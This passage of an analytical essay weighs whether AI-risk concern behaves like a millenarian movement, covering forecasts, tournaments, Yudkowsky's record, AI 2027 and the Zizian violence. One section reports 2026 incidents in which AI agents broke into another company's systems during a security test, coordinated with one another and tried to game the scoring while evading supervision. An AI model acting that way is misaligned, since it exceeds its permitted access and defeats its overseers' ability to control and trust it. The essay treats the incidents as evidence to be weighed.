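Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, argued in a 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", that warnings about AI risk serve some people's interests. He borrowed an economist's observation that Prohibition in the United States had two kinds of supporters: Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who profited because the ban removed their legal competitors. In his account, the Baptists are sincere believers in AI risk, and the bootleggers are the heads of large AI companies who want rules that only large companies can afford to follow. He added that some of the Baptists are paid to be afraid. He also called the believers a millenarian apocalypse cult, and repeated the phrase "apocalypse cult" on X in April 2026, after an attack on Sam Altman's home.

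AI ethics researchers, who study harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination and the exploitation of data labelers, make the opposite accusation. Gebru and Torres argue that companies use the language of safety and of benefiting humanity to evade accountability. Calling a product dangerous also suggests to investors that it is powerful. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Gebru and three colleagues replied that the letter distracted from existing harms and exaggerated what the products could do.

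Andreessen thinks the alarm leads to too much regulation, while the ethics researchers think it leads to too little of the right kind. Both could be correct about different companies, or about one company that welcomes licences for advanced systems but resists liability for its current ones. But an argument from motive that supports opposite conclusions equally well is weak without evidence of what a particular company did.

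A statement is weaker evidence when the speaker has an interest in making it. If a chief executive would call AI world-changing whether or not it was true, the statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's mind. The same applies to Andreessen, who stands to lose money if governments restrict AI. People who gave something up are better witnesses. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's systems, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He may be wrong, but he was not promoting a product.

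Astronomers who asked for telescopes faced similar suspicion about their motives, but they could point to crater counts and sky surveys. AI safety researchers have no equivalent measurement of the chance of losing control of AI, so the suspicion does them more damage.

### The same charge against the accelerationists

Andreessen's opponents can call him religious too. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 consists largely of sentences that begin "We believe", compares AI to the philosopher's stone, and ends with a list of patron saints. He is one of the accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible with little regulation. Their most radical wing calls itself effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a name that mocks effective altruism. An early e/acc website declared "no affinity for biological humans" and promised to preserve "the light of technocapital".

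Torres counts accelerationists as members of the TESCREAL family and describes their quarrel with those who fear AI as a "clash of eschatologies". Epstein compares the two camps to rival denominations. Moynihan sees forerunners of the accelerationists in the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval radicals who thought they could become divine by throwing off moral restraint. He sees another in Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who believed that technology was building a planetary mind. Teilhard wrote that this mind's arrival would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind".

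If people who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up are equally religious, calling them religious can't help anyone choose between them. Brennan also thinks grouping them hides what they disagree about. In Brennan's account, Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many people in AI safety think it could kill everyone or let them live as immortals in a vast structure built from the asteroid belt. Only evidence about AI can show which of these forecasts, if either, is right.

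Torres's own view is the clearest sign that whether AI risk resembles a religion is a separate question from whether AI is dangerous. Torres is one of the leading critics of AI risk as a religion, yet also predicts that AGI would cause human extinction, for partly different reasons from the people they criticise. They told Religion News Service that any attempt to realise the TESCREAL utopia will end in human extinction, and they favour a moratorium on AI research. In an earlier article, which Brennan quotes, Torres wrote that if technology keeps advancing at its present rate, a global catastrophe is almost certainly "a matter of when rather than if".

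### "The AI Messiah"

The remaining argument does bear on how likely the danger is. In *The AI messiah*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Briggs (2022) asked readers to imagine a man who announces that God is coming, perhaps in 20 years and perhaps in 200. The man says that if people prepare properly, they will have heaven on earth and their descendants may spread across the galaxy, but that otherwise they will all die or worse. Briggs argued that most cases for large investments in alignment research have the same form. He gave such arguments almost no weight because the many earlier claims of this kind have all been wrong. A survey of experts would not persuade him either, because the experts in those earlier cases were also believers.

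Readers offered other comparisons. In 1942 a physicist might have warned that atomic weapons were coming and could threaten humanity. In January 2020 a doctor might have said that a new disease would kill millions unless officials closed off a province. In 1519 a scout might have told the Aztec emperor that strangers had landed from enormous ships, and the emperor might have reasoned that priests were always predicting disaster. Briggs answered that he meant only claims that a godlike being is coming and will bring paradise or ruin depending on how we prepare.

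One reader doubted that this class contains many separate cases, because most religions have no messiah who transforms the world, and many of the messiah stories that exist may be copies of the Christian one. The reader also thought AI worries were closer to tales of sorcerers who summon a demon, since a messiah's followers know what he wants and nobody knows what a superintelligence would want. Another reader asked what we should think of the man at the door if his prayers visibly worked, anyone could learn to say them, companies had made billions from them, and they grew more effective every year. We should then take his god seriously, and AI already meets those conditions. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks powerful AI is a fantasy, but it doesn't show that such an AI would be hostile.

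In the most candid exchange, a reader who planned a career in AI safety agreed that clever arguments often mislead, so people who can't check them may be wise to ignore them. He thought his own community was entitled to depart from the base rate because its open criticism and careful thought made it reason better than most millenarians. Members of a sect would probably say much the same. But he also put the chance that his community's reasoning would deteriorate within several years at over 10%, which few sects would concede.

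Briggs had said from the start that he didn't want to talk people out of the concern. He later wrote that he would separate two ideas more clearly. The first, which he still held, was that messianic claims about AI were very likely wrong. The second was that people raised in a Christian culture might express their hopes and fears about AI in messianic language whatever AI was going to do, so the language was no reason to dismiss the concern.

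### Two hundred failures and no success

Briggs's argument becomes easier to judge with numbers. Thelot cites a list on Wikipedia of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, all of them wrong so far. A standard way to turn such a record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that before looking at any cases we consider every success rate equally likely. After s successes in n cases,

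chance that the next one succeeds = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

With no successes in 200 cases, the chance is 1 in 202, or about 0.5%. The odds are 1 to 201. Now suppose we find evidence about AI that is 20 times likelier if the risk is real than if it is not. The odds become 20 to 201, and

chance that the risk is real = 20 ÷ (20 + 201) = 9%.

So even someone who groups AI risk with failed prophecies can arrive at a probability too high to ignore. For comparison, astronomers formally warn governments about an asteroid once the chance of an impact passes 1%.

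The result depends heavily on which class of past cases is used. The table shows the results for four classes, using the same rule and evidence for each. The figures for the fourth class are invented.

| Class of past cases | Record | Starting chance | Chance after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries in which humanity might have died out | 0 in 3,000 | 1 in 3,002 | 0.7% |
| Predictions of the end of the world | 0 in 200 | 1 in 202 | 9% |
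| The same predictions, grouped into ten traditions | 0 in 10 | 1 in 12 | 65% |
| Specialists' warnings about a new technology (invented) | 4 in 20 | 5 in 22 | 85% |

The facts about AI are the same in every row. The third row shows how much the estimate depends on whether a hundred preachers who read the same chapter of Revelation count as a hundred cases or one. It also shows a weakness of Laplace's rule, which gives estimates that are too high when there are few cases, such as a 1 in 12 chance that the next religious prophecy will come true.

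A fairer reference class would contain predictions reached by similar methods. For AI, that means forecasts by scientists and engineers, and their record is mixed. Sceptics can point to the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and to a 1973 British government review, which found that researchers were widely disappointed with their results. These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates. They are weaker evidence about whether such a machine would be dangerous once someone built it.

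There is a further problem with using past failures to judge a forecast of extinction. Imagine a thousand inhabited planets on which people have heard 200 predictions of extinction, all of them baseless. On another thousand planets, each of the 200 predictions had a 1% chance of coming true. The share of these planets that survive all 200 is

0.99<sup>200</sup> = 13%,

or about 134 planets. The historians on those 134 planets look back on 200 failures and no success, exactly like the historians on the safe ones. No survivor anywhere has ever seen an extinction forecast come true. Philosophers disagree about what a survivor should infer from being alive. Safe planets have about seven times as many surviving civilisations in this example, so someone who reasons as a randomly chosen survivor would still lean towards safety.

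This helps AI safety less than its defenders sometimes suppose. Most of the 200 prophets predicted that Christ would return or that the faithful would rise into the sky, and either event would have left many people alive to report it. Their failures are therefore real evidence against their methods. But the list of failures is little evidence for or against a prediction of extinction, so that estimate has to come from other sources, as the estimate for asteroids came from craters and telescopes.

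The remaining number, the factor of 20, represented everything people know about AI itself. If that evidence were twice as likely if the danger were real than if it were not, the probability would rise from 1 in 202 to 1%. If it were a thousand times as likely, the probability would rise to 83%. Briggs deliberately left that evidence aside, and his critics kept telling him to look at it. One compared him to someone who steps into sunshine, hears a famously cheerful man call it a lovely day, and doubts it because of who said so.

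## How far AI safety behaves like a millenarian movement

Briggs judged AI risk by the kind of claim being made. The conduct of the people making the claim is a separate matter and easier to observe. It includes whether they quietly move their dates, explain away contrary evidence, defer to a leader or give up on ordinary action. They don't all behave alike. AI safety is now a research field with staff at companies, universities and government institutes, most of whom treat catastrophe as a possibility they can make less likely. A much smaller circle around Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which he founded in 2000 under another name, considers catastrophe almost certain if AI development continues on its current course. Critics often take the circle's conduct as typical of the field.

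### Yudkowsky's dates

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) collects several dates that Yudkowsky once gave for advanced technologies. In an essay last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought it virtually certain that people would misuse it, and that only a superintelligence built first could save humanity. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The team also announced a new programming language, with concepts that had supposedly "never been seen before". None of this happened. Yudkowsky described some of his dates as targets rather than projections, which is fair for a project he was trying to carry out, but the nanotechnology date was a forecast.

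Yudkowsky has disavowed everything he wrote before 2003, instead of quietly replacing these dates the way the promoters of Nibiru replaced theirs. Garfinkel, who works on AI governance and takes the risk seriously, noticed that the disavowal is mostly about a different mistake, the plan to build a superintelligence without first solving alignment. As far as Garfinkel could find, Yudkowsky has never discussed what the failed forecasts imply about his judgement. A blanket disavowal spares him from working out which habits of thought led to the errors and whether he still has them.

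One of Yudkowsky's later predictions is harder to attribute to his youth. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a small team in a basement having a few insights and writing an AI that then rewrote itself, using little computing power and giving the world hardly any warning. Progress has instead come from large amounts of computing power and data, which is closer to what Hanson expected, though Yudkowsky maintains that he came out of the debate better than Hanson.

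Garfinkel deliberately picked bad predictions, said that a full survey would be more favourable, and gave about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something in his essay. One forecast he did not discuss shows why his selection matters. By early 2022, Yudkowsky had given at least a 16% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Paul Christiano, a more optimistic alignment researcher, gave less than 8%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Anyone comparing the two men as forecasters should therefore at least double the odds in Yudkowsky's favour, though this is only one event and it concerned mathematics rather than extinction.

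Yudkowsky now declines to say when superintelligence will arrive. This avoids his old mistake of predicting a date, but it also gives other people one fewer way to check his claims.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known dated forecast now comes from the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of the next few years. In the story, a fictional company automates its programming and then its research, and reaches superintelligence within about a year. In one of the two endings the company races on and the AI kills humanity, and in the other the company slows down and people keep control. The writers said their goal was "predictive accuracy" and offered prizes for the best rival scenarios.

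Many readers took the title as a prediction that AI would match humans in 2027. The writers meant that 2027 was the likeliest single year, and added a note in November 2025 to say that their medians were later. The two can be far apart. Suppose that 2027 has a 15% chance and that each later year is 15% less likely than the one before. Then

chance of arrival within n years = 1 − 0.85<sup>n</sup>,

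which first passes 50% in the fifth year, 2031. A forecaster could consistently call 2027 the likeliest year and still put the chance that it would be wrong at 85%. But a group that names its forecast after one year can hardly be surprised when people remember the year.

Unlike a prophet, the group published grades for its own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They had expected the best score on a software repair test to reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. They also disclosed an error in a graph published with the AI 2027 scenario. Progress on the length of programming tasks that AI could complete was at 66% of the pace in the faulty graph, but 104%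 of the pace in a corrected version.

People who grade their own forecasts can choose a method that flatters them. Averaging the individual predictions would have given Lifland and Kokotajlo 75% or 84%, depending on the kind of average, but they preferred the lower figure because nearly half of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also listed the scenario's errors. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, but this had not happened. Their largest error, at least by the survey they had chosen as a measure, was in predicting how much attention the public would pay to AI.

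The forecasts have changed several times. In the table, an "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it.

| Published | Forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the likeliest year for human-level AI, with medians later | – |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder in about 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland); superintelligence around 2034 | Later |
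| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) | Earlier |
| August 2026 | Slightly sooner than in April | Earlier |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers, in 2027 | Much earlier |

Unlike prophets, who only move a date later, and only after it has failed, AI Futures Project's forecasters have revised theirs before any deadline, in both directions, and given reasons. The Irish Examiner covered the January revision in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a headline that would also fit a failed prophecy. In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecast and reminded readers of an earlier promise to do so.

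The swings also show how little anyone knows about the date. In August, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three methods of extrapolation had given him nearly the same answer. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that the forecasters might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Less than three months later METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the original scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

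They wrote that the model had been wrong, listed possible reasons and brought the forecast forward by more than a year. That is how forecasters should treat a failed prediction, though I would have preferred a smaller change. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at the bottom of that range AI's contribution is only about 1.2. Correcting the error also made the forecast more alarming, and people who worry about AI find that kind of error easier to admit. But in January the forecasters had also admitted an error in the other direction.

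All these grades are for speed. Someone can predict revenue and test scores perfectly and still be wrong that a superintelligence would kill people.

### What the forecasting tournaments found

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out whose judgement to trust on both questions. From June to October 2022 it ran a tournament for 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. According to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse*, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 2.1% and 12%.

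The participants argued for months and could win money by persuading one another. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few changed their minds. A commenter there quotes the finding that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, which matters for the experts' independence. Another commenter points out that about half the experts dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange conclusions. Estimates of such small risks also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute surveyed the public, people asked for odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates about a million times lower than people asked for percentages.

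By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of the questions were about AI benchmarks, including the mathematics olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the progress that happened a 9.7% chance and experts had given it 24.6%, so both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change.

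It is tempting to conclude that the experts are right about extinction too. Suppose you trusted both groups equally in 2022, so that your own estimate was the average of 0.38% and 3%, or 1.7%. The experts gave the outcomes about 2.5 times as much probability. If that counted fully as evidence for their views on extinction, your trust would shift to 72% and 28%, and

new estimate = 0.72 × 3% + 0.28 × 0.38% = 2.3%.

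Even this generous calculation hardly changes the estimate. A reason to change it even less is that the institute found no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their views of the long-term risks.

More recent rounds have brought the groups closer together on how much AI will matter. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that predicted, in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, where AI would rank by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance. Superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 points and experts by 0.20, leaving both near the level of electricity. Progress overtook some of their forecasts almost at once. Both groups expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, programming tasks that take a person about three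 and a half hours. Before the survey closed, a model had already passed the three-hour mark.

Todd (2026) compared a wider set of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's agents solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, in September 2026, and a computer checked their proof. Todd himself had given that a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and he ranked AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts. Todd co-founded a charity that advises people to work on AI safety, so he has an interest in the result, but he published his own misses along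 with everyone else's.

Current estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe are well below those of the pessimists. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median expert sees a 2% chance that AI will cause the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2050, and a 5% chance by 2100. Four leading AI models, asked a similar question, produced estimates of 6% and 12.3%. Experts surveyed in 2022 gave 12% for the century, but they were different people, so the lower figure doesn't show that anyone became less worried. It may reflect a panel with fewer ties to effective altruism. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) puts the experts' figure for 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid.

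A millenarian movement would not normally invite people who doubt its predictions to bet against them and publish the scores. The superforecasters are also more doubtful about extinction than about harm in general. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the experts gave 62%.

### The misbehaving agents of 2026

For years nobody could test the prediction that an AI would get around obstacles to its goal, because no system was capable enough. In August 2026 METR published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's computers during a security test. Hundreds of agents that were supposed to work in isolation had contacted one another and joined in. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents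 misbehaving.

These incidents are good evidence that training can produce systems that pursue a goal by means their makers did not want, including evading supervision. Anyone who called that idea science fiction in 2016 was mistaken. The incidents don't settle whether a more capable system would try to take control of the world, or could succeed. The agents were pursuing a better score, not power for its own sake, and people discovered what they had done. Nineteen cases are also little help in estimating how often this happens without a count of the times agents behaved properly.

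The incidents should therefore raise a careful person's estimate of catastrophe only modestly, since people who expect ordinary engineering trouble also expected some misbehaviour. If they would have given incidents like these a 60% chance, and people who expect catastrophe 95%, the likelihood ratio is about 1.6, which raises a 5% estimate of catastrophe to about 8%. These percentages are my guesses, but the ratio cannot be very large unless the people expecting ordinary trouble were nearly sure that no such incidents would happen.

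### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Before these incidents, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, had reached a far more confident conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They start from the fact that engineers build a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, without writing its behaviour line by line or understanding the result. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system trained this way ends up wanting things that only resemble what its trainers rewarded, much as evolution rewarded people for finding energy-rich food and produced a species that likes artificial sweeteners. In their view, a superintelligence with such wants would have no use for us and would win any conflict. They add that engineers would have only one chance, because a method of control isn't really tested until it is used on a system able to defeat humanity.

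They compare the prediction to forecasting a game against a strong chess program, where you can tell who will win without knowing which moves the program will make. The comparison holds only if there will be a contest and the machine will be good enough to win it, and those are the points in dispute.

It is hard to say what observation would count against the argument. If someone builds a superintelligence and everyone survives, the title is false, but nobody should run that test to settle an argument. Good behaviour by today's systems counts for little, in their view, because a weak system has fewer ways to profit from bad behaviour. There is sense in this, since a bridge that holds bicycles may still collapse under lorries. But Yudkowsky himself popularised a rule that limits how far anyone can take it. In an essay of 2007 he pointed out that

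chance of doom now = P(AI misbehaves) × chance of doom if it does + P(AI behaves) × chance of doom if it doesn't misbehave.

Suppose someone puts the probability of doom at 50%, thinks it 80% likely that AI agents will misbehave, and would raise the estimate to 55% on seeing them do so. That person must lower it to 30% if the agents behave, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their likelihood, have to average 50%. Anyone who treats the incidents of 2026 as evidence for doom must therefore accept that a clean record would have been evidence against it.

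At least two findings would weaken the claim that training produces alien wants nobody can detect, and both could come before superintelligence. Researchers might learn to read a system's aims from its internal workings and then correctly predict what it does in situations unlike its training. Or unwanted behaviour might become rarer as systems grow more capable, even when they have no sign that anyone is watching. Neither has happened convincingly so far. Yudkowsky and Soares would strengthen their case by saying how much such results would change their views.

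The wider field has given up some of its arguments under criticism. In the 2010s several writers, including Yudkowsky, used a mathematical theorem to argue that any sufficiently rational machine would act as though it were maximising a single quantity, and so would be dangerous. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, and others objected that the theorem implies very little about how a real system would behave. Garfinkel noted in 2022 that people had mostly stopped using the argument.

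Sceptics can be just as hard to move. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people, split into a worried group that put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and a sceptical group that put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither group moved much closer to the other, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap by about one point. So the near future will test some beliefs about AI, but for most people in both groups it will not test the most important one, which is how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe.

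### Authority, money and shared houses

Endorsements from people who live and work together are the least independent. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argued that the community produces knowledge in four places that support one another: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. For example, a student might read about the danger on a forum, get career advice from an organisation with the same outlook, and do research that a sympathetic foundation funds and other members cite. In their account, moral conviction and claims to knowledge become hard to separate, and the community's influence spreads as members take jobs in companies and government.

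This describes how a consensus could form without enough outside checks. It doesn't show that the consensus is wrong, since climate scientists also train their successors and cite one another. But AI safety developed with less review by people who did not share its premises. For years one foundation, Open Philanthropy, supplied much of the money, and much of the research appeared on LessWrong and similar forums rather than in journals.

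Ties are closest around San Francisco Bay, where some members share houses as well as employers and friends. A person there who stops believing in the danger may lose a home, a job and a social circle at once. In 2021 a former MIRI researcher wrote that secrecy and fear of imminent doom at the institute had contributed to her mental breakdown, and others who knew the institute publicly disputed parts of her account. Most people who work on AI safety today do not live like this. Many work for the companies that build AI, where they are more likely to face pressure to play down the danger.

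Yudkowsky has had considerable personal authority. Garfinkel wrote his essay because he thought newcomers were deferring to Yudkowsky too much and frightening themselves more than the arguments warranted, and he posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of the community's own meeting places. The AI 2027 group's authority is easier to check. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recommends Kokotajlo for his largely accurate 2021 forecast of the years to 2026, and Lifland for his ranking in forecasting competitions. The blog belongs to Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, so this is partly self-promotion, but readers can look up the old forecasts.

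The AI safety community has also paid for criticism of its views. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its mind about AI risk. Both first-prize essays gave reasons for less alarm, and one of them attacked an argument made by Soares. A sceptic might answer that the foundation chose the judges and continued to fund the same work afterwards.

Corrections from outsiders, which a closed sect would have reasons to ignore, have had clearer effects. In 2025 a physicist who writes as "titotal" found serious faults in the model behind AI 2027, and Lifland moved his own forecast to a later date, partly because of corrections to the model. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute revised a report after a reader objected to how it had worded a survey result. Titotal then published a full explanation of that error too.

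### Who thinks doom is nearly certain

On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky published an essay saying that humanity would almost certainly fail to align AI and could only try to "die with dignity". The date left some readers unsure how literally to take it. He defined dignity as whatever raises the chance of survival, however slightly, and told readers to keep working, so the essay is less fatalistic than it sounds.

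He has since campaigned for governments to stop the building of superintelligence. He and Soares want an international treaty that would restrict the most advanced computer chips and ban research towards more powerful systems. People who campaign for a treaty think human action can make a difference, which puts them closer to what Wessinger calls avertive apocalypticism. The remedy is extreme, since states would have to uphold the ban by force if necessary. A few people at the edges of the movement have themselves turned to violence.

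Near-certainty is rare outside that circle. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 25% and continues to build AI. Lifland and his colleagues think companies are not on course to align the systems they expect in 2027, and want the whole industry to pause until there is an international agreement. Most of the field does less dramatic work, such as testing models before release, monitoring agents and studying how networks represent information.

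Garfinkel thought excessive certainty does harm even if the danger is real. It can lead people to neglect other risks, including others from AI, and make new members anxious. It also gives outsiders a reason to see the whole field as a cult.

| Mark | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Date-setting and revision | Yudkowsky's early dates failed, and he has not examined why; AI 2027 took its name from a single year | The AI 2027 group grades its forecasts in public and has moved them both later and earlier |
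| Protection from disconfirmation | Yudkowsky and Soares discount good behaviour by current AI and name no clear test short of superintelligence | Tournaments scored forecasts of AI progress; researchers dropped some arguments; sceptics of extinction are equally hard to move |
| Charismatic authority and closed community | Newcomers defer to Yudkowsky; members share funders, forums and sometimes houses | Members criticise him openly, fund opposing essays and accept corrections from outsiders |
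| Fatalism or extreme remedies | Yudkowsky's circle thinks doom nearly certain without a worldwide ban | That circle campaigns for a treaty; the median expert puts an AI catastrophe this century at 5%, and most researchers work on ordinary safeguards |

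## Violence in the name of preventing catastrophe

Very few people who expect a catastrophe hurt anyone because of it. If Billet's survey holds for the whole country, roughly 80 million American adults think the world will end in their lifetime, and almost all of them are peaceful. But belief in an imminent, total disaster can persuade a violent person, or a group in trouble, that they are entitled to kill.

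### How a prophecy becomes a licence

People normally refrain from killing because the victim's life matters, because it is illegal and because there are other ways to settle a dispute. Someone who thinks everyone is about to die can dismiss each of these reasons. To them, one life counts for little against eight billion, courts and parliaments work too slowly, and force against anyone helping to cause the disaster seems like self-defence. Nazi leaders who believed in *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion* reasoned this way about Jews. People who reason this way assume the danger is real, so the argument is just as persuasive to them when the danger is imaginary.

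In *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (2000), Wessinger compared groups that had been involved in violence. Outsiders attacked some, as federal agents attacked the Branch Davidians. She called others "fragile" because they turned to violence when internal troubles and outside opposition threatened the goal that mattered most to them. Revolutionary groups believed they had to fight to bring about the new world. In her account, doctrine alone rarely explains a killing. The group's dealings with police, relatives and critics matter too, and a heavy-handed raid can seem to confirm a prophecy of persecution. Wessinger studied groups that had become notorious, so her cases can't show how often millenarian groups turn violent.

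The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo was both fragile and revolutionary. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, at first taught that followers could prevent nuclear war by spreading his teaching. But too few people joined, voters rejected the sect's candidates in 1990, and he increasingly taught that only believers would survive. He also taught that killing a sinner could improve the victim's next life. Members murdered several critics, and in March 1995 they released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The sect had itself become a hazard because its members were arming for the catastrophe Asahara predicted.

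### The Zizians

Outsiders call a small group around Ziz LaSota the "Zizians". LaSota is a computer engineering graduate who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to join the rationalists and effective altruists. Members reject the name and say they have no leader. Most are vegans and anarchists, and they accused AI researchers of ignoring animal welfare. LaSota taught that the two halves of a person's brain can have different values and genders. She and her friends also took Yudkowsky's work on decision theory to an extreme, concluding that one should never give in to a threat, whatever the consequences. The original idea is that someone known never to pay blackmailers will receive fewer threats, and it does not recommend violence.

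The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that ran workshops for rationalists, stopped inviting LaSota after its staff became worried about her ideas and behaviour. In 2019 she and three others protested against one of its events in California, some of them in robes and masks. They accused the center and MIRI of discriminating against trans women and misusing donations. Police arrested all four. A rationalist then anonymously published a warning that called the group a cult and coined its name.

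WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) links the Zizians to six deaths, including those of two members. The table lists the charges, which are allegations.

| Event | Who died | Legal position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the landlord Curtis Lind in Vallejo, California, November 2022 | Emma Borhanian, a member, whom Lind shot | Two members due for trial in January 2027; a lawyer for one says the client is not guilty |
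| Shooting in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania, December 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko | Their daughter Michelle, a member, has faced murder charges since June 2026; she had earlier denied any role |
| Stabbing in Vallejo, 17 January 2025 | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder faces a murder charge |
| Shootout in Coventry, Vermont, 20 January 2025 | David Maland, a border agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, a member | Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder; prosecutors seek the death penalty |

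The cases have moved slowly. The September hearing in Youngblut's Vermont case was the first in more than a year (Keays 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). Youngblut's lawyers dispute the official account of the shooting (Keays 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). Ramer reports in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* that the authorities do not think Michelle Zajko acted alone.

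LaSota faces a federal charge of possessing guns while a fugitive. None of the known charges against her are for the killings. The Associated Press reported that a judge ordered an examination earlier in 2026 to determine whether she was fit to stand trial. In November, Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reported that she would represent herself.

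None of the victims worked on AI. Lind had sued members of the group for unpaid rent and was due to testify against two of them, the Zajkos were a member's parents, and Maland had stopped a car. Several members had moved in rationalist circles and cared about AI. Snyder dictated a long letter to Yudkowsky from jail, saying he was a former follower, and Yudkowsky refused to read it. But nobody has shown that fear of AI led to any of the deaths. The group was isolated and in conflict with a landlord and the police, and it looks more like one of Wessinger's fragile groups than like one carrying out a plan to save the world. Excluding LaSota protected the rationalists' workshops, but it probably also left her friends with fewer people who would argue with her.

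### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The attack on Altman's home has a much clearer link to AI. In the early hours of 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at his San Francisco house and set fire to its gate. Less than an hour later, police say, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that he faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, and federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May.

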